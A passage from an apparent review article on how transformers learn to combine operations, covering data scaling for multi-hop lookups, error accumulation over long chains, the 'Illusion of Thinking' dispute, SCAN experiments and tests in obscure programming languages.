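In one experiment, a GPT-2-style transformer was trained on 10,000 examples with 50 symbols. Every question in the main test combined table entries that had appeared in training. Even 5,000 examples would have put all these questions inside coverage with k = 1, but the model often needed stronger evidence. It learned questions with more shared contexts sooner, and its accuracy on those with little evidence improved slowly even over 50,000 passes through the data. On other questions, which needed an unseen table entry, its accuracy stayed at chance (2%).

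The model's internal states were similar for pairs of symbols that led to the same b, and they clustered more tightly when the pairs shared more contexts. These states did not necessarily resemble any word in the vocabulary, so the logit lens could miss a hidden step that the model had learned.

### Why the data requirement grows so quickly

Chang and colleagues prove that, with n symbols, a learner limited to k-coverage needs about n^(2.5 − 0.5/k) random examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to answer every new combination of seen table entries. The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows.

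A rough count gives the same exponent. Each of the n³ possible inputs appears among N examples with probability about p = N/n³. Two fragments, each a pair (x₁, x₂), have n possible contexts in common, and both appear with a given context with probability p². They therefore share about np² contexts in the data. When this number is small, the chance that they share at least k contexts is roughly (np²)ᵏ. About n fragments lead to each hidden symbol, and substitutions can link them all once each has around one equivalent partner, which requires n(np²)ᵏ ≈ 1. Solving for N gives N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

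The measured exponent for two hops was 2.26, close to the prediction for k = 2. The table also includes models trained to write out the hidden symbols and a parallel task in which two separate lookups feed a third. The last column is 2 raised to the exponent.

| Task | Hidden symbols written out? | Measured exponent | Growth in data when the number of symbols doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | no | 2.26 | 4.8 times |
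| Two parallel lookups, then a third | no | 2.43 | 5.4 times |
| Three hops | no | 2.58 | 6.0 times |
| Two hops | yes | 2.09 | 4.3 times |
| Three hops | yes | 1.76 | 3.4 times |
| Five hops | yes | 1.80 | 3.5 times |

Without written steps, each added lookup makes the data requirement grow faster with the number of symbols. Larger models did not slow this growth. For two lookups, the growth exponent was 2.13 for a transformer with 68 million weights, 2.26 with 96 million and 2.28 with 1.5 billion. A small Mamba model had an exponent of 2.00, but this was measured over a narrower range of symbol counts.

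Redhardt and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger networks generalised better to new module combinations when they had enough data. Their tasks differ from random tables, which have no simple rule for a larger network to discover and in which f₁ and f₂ share no entries. Chang and colleagues note that networks could also generalise from properties such as the fact that order doesn't matter in addition, or by using the same operation in both positions. Natural language offers such opportunities, so the exponents should not be read as forecasts for large language models.

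### When one variable acts twice

Substitution becomes much less useful if a symbol affects the answer in two ways. In the question "Who was president in year X of the country that hosted the World Cup that year?", the year selects both the country and the president. France hosted in both 1938 and 1998, so these years lead to the same bridge entity but different presidents. A learner that only compares final answers therefore has no basis for treating the two years as alike.

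Chang and colleagues call this *path ambiguity*. They tested it by feeding x₂ into both tables. With 50 symbols, there were about 61,000 possible combinations of the seen table entries. On the ordinary two-hop task, GPT-2 answered new combinations almost perfectly after training on about 20,000 examples. With path ambiguity, it still failed to generalise fully after training on 50,000. Using a model with 1.5 billion weights or switching to the Mamba architecture did not solve the problem.

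Accuracy reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but the model had still not formed one internal state for each hidden symbol. It grouped inputs by the combination of hidden symbol and x₂, as if France in 1938 and France in 1998 were unrelated countries. Writing out the hidden symbol improved accuracy but did not remove the problem. A model that writes "France" still has to learn how France and the year together determine the president, and substitution gives it little evidence that the same France is involved each time.

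### Learning the parts first

If a network already knows each part of a task, it might be expected to need few examples of the whole. Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, set out four hypotheses about how many examples a composed task would take:

1. a small, constant number;
2. fewer than its hardest sub-task;
3. fewer than all its sub-tasks together;
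4. more than all its sub-tasks together.

In one of their tasks, the input is a row of words in which main words alternate with neighbours. The main words form a trail in which the last two letters of each word match the first two letters of the next, and the next word may be anywhere in the row. The model must follow the trail but write only the neighbour to the right of each main word. To get from one answer word to the next, it steps left to the main word, finds the match and steps right, without writing any of these steps. The sub-tasks show these operations separately. They include copying a row forwards or backwards, and following the trail while writing the main words.

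Thomm and colleagues trained a LLaMA model with 150 million weights from scratch on the sub-tasks and the composed task together. It learned every sub-task, but needed about a million examples of the composed task, roughly ten times as many as it needed for all the sub-tasks combined. A model trained without the sub-tasks did about as well, which suggests that the first model had not reused them. The fourth hypothesis also fitted the three other composed tasks best, including multi-digit multiplication. In these comparisons, a task counts as learned only at nearly perfect accuracy, so they don't show partial progress.

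The data contained enough information to learn the task from fewer examples. A simple search procedure, given the sub-tasks, found the right way to combine them from a single example. Its problem was easier than LLaMA's, because it did not have to discover the sub-tasks. The transformer did better when its training included the hidden steps. A smaller model with 28 million weights learned to predict the intermediate words from its middle and later layers, and it then mastered the task with 300,000 examples. The larger model scored 0% with that number. However, 300,000 was more than the sub-tasks needed together.

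These results fit the idea that a model that learns an operation on its own cannot necessarily use it in the middle of another computation. Thomm and colleagues did not trace the circuits, so they cannot say whether the operations were in the wrong layers, in incompatible representations or unused. They also proved that, for some specially constructed families of problems, networks that memorise their training data need far more examples than an ideal learner. The proof relies on assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, and does not show that their four tasks belong to such a family.

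### Recall without written steps in recent models

In 2026, language models still recalled single facts much more reliably than they combined them. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their reasoning mode switched off. When the models had to recall every fact from memory, accuracy was 37–64% at two hops and at most 12% at four or more, although they could recall each fact on its own. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, all three models scored at least 94% for up to three hops, despite 16 decoy chains.

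This performance with prompted facts is markedly better than the results reported a year earlier in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). In that study, language models tended to guess at random when a prompt included distracting premises. A three-layer transformer that the researchers trained on the task also guessed at first, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy.

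Longer chains remain difficult even with the facts in the prompt. In *ImplicitHop*'s test with invented names, Kimi scored 29% at six hops and the other two models fell to chance. When the same kind of chain used real names, the models could also draw on their memory, and accuracy at six hops was 36–71%. In a separate test on artificial graphs, the three models almost always named a direct neighbour of a starting point but found a point two steps away only 9–40% of the time. Twelve other models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion weights, showed the same pattern.

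*Think Fast* (2026) found better performance, with the best models reliably tracking data over five or six hops without a chain of thought. It used 43 benchmarks and, according to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, extended earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt. Its results do not contradict those of *ImplicitHop*, which tested different models on different tasks, but they show that no single number of hops is a general limit.

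Scores on real facts may also overstate how well models combine facts. Balesni and colleagues found signs that the gap between answering directly and writing out the steps first shrinks in larger models, but warned that these models may have memorised more two-hop answers from their training text. The 37–64% in *ImplicitHop*'s memory test could therefore include some memorised answers.

Studies of the models' internal states suggest where the other answers go wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that models often find the bridge entity correctly but do not use it in their higher layers, as in Wang and colleagues' transformer before grokking. The same model can also use both two-hop circuits and shortcuts that bypass the bridge entity, as Lindsey and others found in Claude 3.5 Haiku (cited by Balesni and colleagues).

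## Written steps, long chains and accumulating errors

A model that writes down the bridge entity can read it back as text, so it no longer needs a second lookup in the same pass. In the digit tasks, writing the steps also reduces what the model has to learn. To answer directly, it must learn 10,000 answers, one for each of the ten starting digits in 1,000 tasks. If it writes "9, 7, 5" for "A B J 6", each step applies one visible operation to one visible digit, and the tables for the ten operations have only 100 entries in total. The model must still pick the right operation and digit at each step. This is why the transformers that Abedsoltan and colleagues studied could solve new parity tasks with written steps but not without them.

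Writing out the steps does not give a model an operation it lacks. If J never occurred in training, the model can write 9 and 7 correctly but will still have to guess the last digit.

Each step also has to be small enough for a single pass through the model. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer transformer with about 10.6 million weights that was trained to multiply by splitting numbers into parts. For 983 × 43, it had to write (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3), work out the partial products and add them. It got the single-digit products and the zeros right, and it could add two numbers almost perfectly. But the format required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step, and it scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication. According to the paper, it failed because such a sum needs more than six layers. If so, writing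 a running total after each number should help, because every step would then add only two numbers.

### Starting a second piece of reasoning

A model may learn two operations, each with its own written reasoning, and still write out only one of them when a task needs both. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on several separate skills, including finding the next letter of the alphabet and multiplication involving a letter's ASCII code (the number computers use to store it). After ordinary training on both of these skills, the model solved only 3.6% of tasks that combined them. All its answers contained the multiplication reasoning, but none contained the next-letter reasoning.

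In ordinary training examples, the reasoning always starts straight after the question, so the model never sees one piece of reasoning follow another. Yin and colleagues therefore took some examples, inserted random letters between the question and the reasoning, and marked the letters as if they were an earlier step. At test time, they added one marker to start the first piece of reasoning and another to start the second. Accuracy on the same combination rose to 96.3%, and 98.9% of answers contained both kinds of reasoning. Random letters worked better than more realistic text, perhaps because they do not favour any particular kind of earlier step.

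The improvement was much smaller on two other pairs of skills, where accuracy rose from 60.9% to 63.3% and from 72.1% to 74.3%. When Yin and colleagues trained a separate model for each skill and merged their weights, accuracy on one pair fell from 54.8% to 19.2%. The method also assumes that the user knows how many skills a task needs, and the second marker signals to the model that another step is due. Yin and colleagues tested combinations of up to three skills and left generalisation to longer chains for later work.

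### How errors accumulate

Even if every step is familiar, a long chain gives a model many chances to make a mistake. Suppose each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the answer. A chain of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. The length at which the success rate falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

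| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it lets a model complete chains ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that models can improve slowly on short tests while improving rapidly on long tasks.

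Real errors are not independent, and when they cluster in some problems, more chains are free of mistakes. Suppose a model averages 99% per step, but all its mistakes fall in one tenth of the problems, where it gets only 90% of steps right. About 90% of its 100-step chains will then be correct, compared with 37% if errors were independent. But accuracy may fall as the text gets longer, and then a measurement on the first few steps will overestimate accuracy over the whole chain.

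Checking each step can help a great deal. If a model catches nine errors out of ten and redoes those steps with its usual 99% accuracy, its error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.11%, and it gets all 100 steps of a chain right about 90% of the time. This assumes that the check never flags a correct step and that the second attempt is independent of the first. If the model has learned a wrong entry in J's table, checking the step against the same table will not reveal the mistake.

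Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, analysed what happens when a chain can recover. Let ε be the probability that a step turns a correct intermediate value into a wrong one, and c the probability that a step turns a wrong value back into the correct one. The probability sₙ that the value is correct after n steps is then

sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

If a correct chain goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and a wrong one recovers with probability c, accuracy approaches c/(c + ε) as the chain gets longer. With ε at 1% and no recovery, accuracy approaches zero. With ε still at 1% and c at 9%, accuracy never falls below 90%, however long the chain.

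Dziri and colleagues use c as an upper limit on the chance that a wrong value leads back to the right one. They expect c to be much smaller than ε, the error rate per step, because in their tasks such recoveries happen only by chance. This is reasonable for a model that never rereads its steps. A model that does reread them can find and correct a mistake, so its accuracy need not decline exponentially. The argument also sets no lower limit on ε, so it cannot be used to work out the length at which a transformer must fail.

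### Multiplication, puzzles and familiar sub-graphs

*Faith and Fate* is better known for its experiments, which tested models from 2023. Dziri and colleagues described each problem as a *computation graph*, a diagram in which each node is a value, with arrows leading to it from the values used to compute it. For 7 × 49, the graph starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so 3 is the last digit and 6 is carried. Multiplying 7 by 4 and adding the carried 6 gives 34, and putting the 3 after it gives 343. The depth of the graph is the number of steps on its longest path.

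The other tasks, besides multiplication, were logic puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house and which pet each owner has, and a dynamic programming problem. Dynamic programming solves a large problem by building on the solutions to smaller ones. This problem was to choose numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two are neighbours in the list.

Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 answered 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications correctly, and ChatGPT 55%. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to almost zero on the largest. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on each task to find out whether the models just needed more training.

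| Task | Training examples | Largest problems in training |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 1.8 million | up to four digits per number, with the two digit counts multiplying to at most 9 |
| Dynamic programming | 142,000 | five numbers |
| Logic puzzles | 41,000 | four houses with four attributes |

GPT-3 then solved new problems of the trained sizes almost perfectly but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out the steps did not change this, and neither did training it on multiplication for much longer in the hope of grokking. The larger problems are longer than those in training, so they lie outside the span. The experiment shows that GPT-3 did not extend its procedure to longer inputs, which is different from failing to recombine operations in familiar positions.

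Mistakes spread from one written step to the next. Values that the models computed correctly from wrong inputs usually outnumbered values they computed wrongly from correct inputs. Even among correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size missing from training, 82.3% had at least one error in the written steps.

For each value in a model's written work, Dziri and colleagues also counted how often the sub-graph containing that value and all the computations leading to it occurred in the training data. Sub-graphs from correctly solved problems had occurred significantly more often than those from failed ones. The researchers interpret this as evidence that transformers match familiar pieces of computation without learning the general procedure. The correlation fits that explanation, but a model that had learned the operations could also produce it if the model was more reliable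 on the cases that were most common in training.

### Multiplication since then

By 2026, language models had improved at multiplying without written steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, when models give only the answer, most solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications, but five-digit multiplication is still too hard for the most advanced models.

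The difficulty of a multiplication depends on more than the number of digits. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) multiplies the total number of digits by the number of nonzero digits and finds that this product strongly predicts accuracy. By this measure, 4,000 × 3,000 scores 16 and 4,321 × 3,765 scores 64. This makes sense if each nonzero digit adds work, since long multiplication needs no partial product for a zero.

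With a calculator, a model only has to copy the two numbers into the request and copy the answer back, so the arithmetic stays reliable as the numbers grow. A tool that only stores information is a more informative case. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gave small Mamba and LSTM models an external memory accessed through pointers. After training on additions of five-digit numbers, the models added 1,000-digit numbers without error. Mamba models also learned to multiply by one-digit and two-digit numbers, and remained accurate when the other number was far longer than any in training. These models used a different architecture from GPT-3, so the comparison is not exact, but their success shows that a model trained on short inputs need not fail on longer ones.

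### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In 2025, a similar pattern in newer models led to a public dispute. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which their developers had trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
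- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers along a line, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

As the puzzles grew, every model's accuracy eventually dropped to almost zero. Near that point, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limits. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help with Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

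Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by the language model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. At about ten tokens per move, an output limit of 64,000 tokens allows the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk tower but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. Models also sometimes stopped early, and one wrote that it did so "to avoid making this too long". Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that the puzzle is solvable with a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or there are at most 2k − 1 pairs, so six or more pairs cannot cross in the three-person boat that Shojaee and colleagues used. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks. Their programs were nearly always right, though he ran only a few trials.

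In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and their main result remained. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which need only 127 or 255 moves, and the first wrong move in an eight-disk solution typically came at around move 40. They also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which needs 11 moves. Lawsen accepts that the failures start well below the output limit and suggests that models end their answers early. Stopping early could explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

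The sudden collapse may partly result from errors accumulating over more moves. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the probability of success. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per move would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. Plotted against the number of disks, the success rate drops sharply even though the model is equally reliable on every move.

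To test whether random sampling of tokens caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token. The model still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but not execution errors, which a model can make without random sampling.

A constant error rate leaves much unexplained. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, and only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had little practice with them. Lawsen points out that each move in Tower of Hanoi is easy to determine, though the whole solution is long. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) combines these ideas in a model of compounding errors that includes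 the length of the solution, the number of possible moves and how local their effects are.

Neither side's evidence settles whether the models can reason. A correct program shows that a model can produce the rule for any number of disks, but Shojaee and colleagues note that such programs probably occur in its training data, and they excluded tools for this reason. An illegal move after 100 legal ones does not show that a model lacks the operation of moving a disk.

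### Carrying out a given plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that gives the model the plan and all the facts it needs. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the models answered without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

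The experiment also showed that mistakes lead to more mistakes, a pattern Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. The more of a model's earlier answers they replaced with wrong ones, the lower its accuracy was on turn 100. Models with over 200 billion weights handled a long history of correct answers almost perfectly but were still affected by wrong ones. Self-conditioning only starts after a mistake, so it cannot lower the chance of a flawless run, but it matters for tasks in which the model could otherwise recover.

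When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, earlier mistakes no longer affected them, even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations, and the prompt left out their reasoning from earlier turns. Removing earlier turns from the prompt also reduced the effect of earlier mistakes on models that did not write out their reasoning.

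Finally, they measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, none of the models could add more than six. The table gives results for four reasoning models from 2025. The last column shows the accuracy per step that would give an 80% success rate at that length if errors were independent.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
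|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5's chain was 18 times as long as Gemini's, although their implied accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. But a model can add numbers in any order or in groups, so these lengths may not apply to tasks where each step depends on the one before. Real tasks also require a model to choose its next action, which this addition task does not.

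### Hiding the rest of the work

If earlier text can mislead a model, it may help to hide the text that the current step does not need. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, using expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1) and keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is kept as 6, and adding 1 gives 7. An ordinary chain of thought puts every step in one growing text. A *recursive model* opens a separate text for each subproblem, reads only that text while solving it, and passes only the answer back.

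Yang and colleagues trained two six-layer transformers, one recursive and one ordinary, on the same calculations. The recursive model needed fewer examples to reach high accuracy on new expressions like those in training, but the ordinary model caught up with enough data. They then trained both kinds only on calculations whose full written record had at most 595 tokens, and tested them on longer ones.

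| Length relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25–1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5–2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3–5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The ordinary model could in principle have done just as well. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer reading the full text can imitate a recursive one with a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more weights, which explains why the two perform similarly on familiar kinds of data. But the full text also contains clues that happen to predict the answer in training without being part of the calculation. For example, an intermediate result may always equal the final answer. If training favours the simplest rule that fits, the model may learn to copy that result.

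They also prove that such a shortcut must give a wrong answer to at least one trained subproblem when the surrounding text is removed. Suppose a rule that reads the full text fits the training data and is simpler than every fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem. If it still answered every trained subproblem correctly without the surrounding text, it would itself be a fitting rule that needs only the subproblem, which contradicts the assumption.

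To test whether trained models take such shortcuts, Yang and colleagues planted misleading clues in six ways. The ordinary models scored at least 99.7% when the clue matched the correct answer. When it did not, their accuracy fell to 0.3–14.7%, and they gave the answer suggested by the clue in 70–99% of cases. The recursive models, which had no access to the clues, scored 86.0–99.7%.

This is strong evidence that models use planted shortcuts, but it does not prove that shortcuts caused the failures on longer calculations. Longer texts also put tokens in positions the model never saw in training, which caused problems for some of the transformers that Pruthi and colleagues studied. Recursive models mostly avoid this problem because their separate texts stay short. Their accuracy still fell most on the longest calculations, where some of these texts were also longer than any in training.

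Recursion could help with J in the middle of a digit task, even if J occurred in training only in first and third position. A separate text containing just "J 7" is the same whichever position the step comes from, so a model that has learned to answer it will also answer it when the step comes second. Yang and colleagues' guarantee covers only subproblems that occurred in training, so it does not help if J never occurred there.

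## What happens when an operation is missing from training

Training data can lack the operation J to different degrees. J may appear in every position except the second, appear only on its own, or never appear. Models have failed in all three cases, although the first two include examples from which to learn J's table.

### An operation missing from one position

In the parity experiments by Abedsoltan and colleagues, the model did no better than chance when training had never put bit 5 in second position, but it did well when training had never paired bits 4 and 6. The paper's examples list the three relevant bits in numerical order, so bit 5 comes second in 20 of the 120 possible tasks. Training left out those 20, but the model still saw bit 5 first in ten tasks and last in six. In the experiment that left out the pair, bits 4 and 6 still appeared, with other bits, in every position they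 held in the omitted tasks.

A model can score at chance even if it gets only one step wrong. The answer is either odd or even, so a model that found the first and third bits correctly but used some other bit in place of bit 5 would still be right about half the time. The theorem's learner would make this kind of mistake, because its list for the second position would not contain bit 5.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* reports an experiment with two operations on short strings of letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. F2 moves the first letter to the end. A model trained only on F1 followed by F2 had to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC for the first step, but then labelled the second step F2 and answered HFCU. The right answer was HUSP, because shifting a letter 13 places twice returns it to itself.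 In training, the second operation had always been F2, so the model could fit the data without using the prompt's label for the second operation.

### An operation seen only on its own

SCAN commands translate into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left" means two left turns and a jump. In one 2018 experiment, Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on "jump" only as a complete command, while "walk", "run" and "look" also appeared in longer ones. "Jump" made up about a tenth of training presentations, so the networks had plenty of practice with the word itself. Even so, the best network translated only 1.2% of the longer commands with "jump" correctly.

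When "turn left" was the command that occurred only on its own in training, the best score was 90.3%. This was higher than for "jump" because the action of turning left also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left". The networks had therefore produced it as part of many longer sequences, whereas they had produced the jump action only by itself. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) confirmed this explanation in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* by changing the meaning of "jump" to the walking action. The word still occurred only once in training, but a transformer handled it almost perfectly in longer commands.

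Lake and Baroni also added a few longer commands with "jump" to the training data and tested the network on the rest.

| Longer "jump" commands in training | Accuracy on other longer "jump" commands |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% |
| 8 | 38.3% |
| 16 | 77.8% |
| 32 | 88.4% |

The networks learned a lot from 32 examples, given that there are more than 7,000 such commands. But someone who had grasped the rule would need none, or perhaps one. Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract systematic rules. The errors on "turn left" partly support this conclusion. One network handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not "jump right and turn left". In a small English-to-French test, another network was trained on the sentence "I am daxy" 1,000 times and then translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy" correctly. It translated all eight correctly for "tired", which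 had occurred in 80 different constructions.

Patel and colleagues suspected that the failure was partly due to the training data, which had only three other verbs from which a model could learn how verbs combine. They added verbs that follow the same grammar, such as "swim" and "clap", and removed old examples so that the training set didn't grow. The test was unchanged, and "jump" still occurred just once, on its own. As the number of other verbs increased, accuracy rose until transformers were nearly perfect. About 2,000 training examples could be enough, less than a fifth of the original number. In one test, where the training data had 100 verbs in longer commands and ten that occurred only alone, the best transformer got 94.5% of 77,060 commands right.

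The added verbs seem to help the network recognise "jump" as a verb. A network represents each word by a vector called an embedding, and the embedding of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs as their number grew. Lake and Baroni had found little similarity between "jump" and the other verbs when there were only three other verbs. They compared their network's internal states for different commands, on a scale where 1 means that two states point in the same direction. The closest match for "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the closest match for "jump" was "run", at 0.15.

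In another experiment, Patel and colleagues first trained a transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then on the original SCAN data. The model did very poorly on "jump" when they updated all its weights in the second stage, but was nearly perfect when they updated only the embeddings and the output layer. Both versions had the same final training data and test, so the model had evidently learned how verbs combine in the first stage, then lost this when all its weights were trained on three verbs.

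These results show that the original diagnosis was too strong. Standard networks can apply a rule to a word they have seen once if enough other words follow the same rule. The training data still never use "jump" in a longer command, so logically they still don't determine what such a command means. But with the extra verbs, training finds a different solution among those that fit the data. The extra verbs also make the comparison with people fairer, since an adult who learns the verb "dax" already knows thousands of others.

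The transformers still struggled when most of the added verbs had only one example in a longer command and a few had 500. Ordinary text is similarly uneven, with a few very common words and many rare ones. Larger transformers also overfitted when there were few verbs, although all sizes did almost perfectly on a random selection of unseen commands.

### An operation that never occurs

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* removes operations from training completely. Its models wrote out the string after each step, and an answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

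| What is new | Example of training tasks | Example of a test task | Correct chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (F1, F1) | (F1, F1) | 100% |
| Combination | (F1, F1), (F1, F2), (F2, F1) | (F2, F2) | 0.01% |
| One operation | (F1, F1) | (F1, F2) | 0% |
| Operation in both steps | (F1, F1) | (F2, F2) | 0% |

As with blick, a model that has never seen F2 cannot know what it does, so the two zeros at the bottom were almost inevitable. They are therefore weak evidence about whether a model can reason.

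The 0.01% is more surprising, because both operations occur in both positions in training and the test task lies inside the span. The models always wrote the first step correctly and almost always got the second one wrong. A shortcut would explain this, because only one of the three training tasks starts with F2, and it continues with F1. A model can therefore learn that F1 always follows F2 and answer (F2, F2) as if it were (F2, F1). This would be right only for strings on which F1 and F2 agree, such as ANAN, which both turn into NANA. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976 with four letters, or 0.006%, which rounds to the reported 0.01%. The researchers also conclude that their models copied the most similar chain from training.

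Checking only the final answer can miss errors in the intermediate steps. Models trained on (F1, F2) and tested on (F2, F1) always gave the right answer, even though their intermediate step was always wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the models could follow the trained order and still produce the right string. When F1 was replaced with an operation that reverses the string, the order mattered, and both the steps and the answers were always wrong.

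Results from such small models may not apply to large ones. The revised paper partly addresses this with models of 62,000 to 3 billion weights trained from scratch and two fine-tuned pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. On the new combination, Llama reached 8.52% and Qwen 0.01%. Both scored 0% when an operation was new.

The lack of variety in the training data is a more serious problem. Two operations and two steps give only four tasks, and leaving one out lets a model learn a shortcut. Pretrained models can also learn that shortcut during fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues' transformers needed a few mixed tasks in training before they could combine functions they had seen separately. The 0.01% result is good evidence that models can fail inside the span when training tasks are few and regular, but it does not show that they must fail on new combinations in general.

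The models recovered quickly with a little fine-tuning. When only about 15 in 100,000 examples came from the new task, they could already generalise to the rest of it. The paper calls this a patch that slightly widens what counts as familiar. But the models could not have memorised the answers for so many strings from so few examples, so they must have learned something general about the new task. F1 needs only 26 letter replacements, and every four-letter string shows up to four of them. To find out whether a model has learned the operation or only the task, researchers would have to teach it F2 in one task and then test F2 in others.

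### Defining the operation in the prompt

If a new operation is made of known ones, a model may need only a definition. Suppose the prompt defines a new operation K as A followed by C. The model can then replace (K, B, J) with (A, C, B, J). It has already learned each of these operations, but the task now has four steps instead of three, so the remaining difficulty is its length.

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested definitions on a much larger scale, using five obscure programming languages. In Brainfuck, for example, programs are written with only eight symbols, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Five models received the full documentation of a language and had to solve 80 short programming problems in it. The best models solved all 80 in both Python and JavaScript, but the highest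 score in the obscure languages with documentation alone was 6.2%.

Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average, which could be due to chance. Letting the models run their programs and correct them up to five times raised the best score to 11.2%. The models solved only problems from the easiest of the four levels. Examples may help more when a language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier experiment in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language derived from Python.

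These languages are rare in training data, but not necessarily absent. GitHub, a code-sharing site, has 2,028 projects labelled as Brainfuck and 684,596 labelled as Python. GPT-5.4, one of the models, made different kinds of errors in different languages. In Brainfuck and in Befunge-98, where programs run across a two-dimensional grid, it mostly wrote valid code that did the wrong thing. In the other three languages, 70–100% of its programs were invalid. It could apparently use Brainfuck's basic commands but not combine them reliably, whereas in Whitespace it failed to produce usable commands.

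### Delegating the operation to a tool

Models did far better on the same problems when they could work as *agents*, which edit files and run programs themselves. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents unlimited test runs and three attempts at each problem. GPT-5.4 solved all 80 Whitespace problems as an agent, but had solved none when it had only the documentation and eight attempts at each. Its training data contained no more Whitespace than before, so a shortage of training examples cannot by itself explain the earlier failure.

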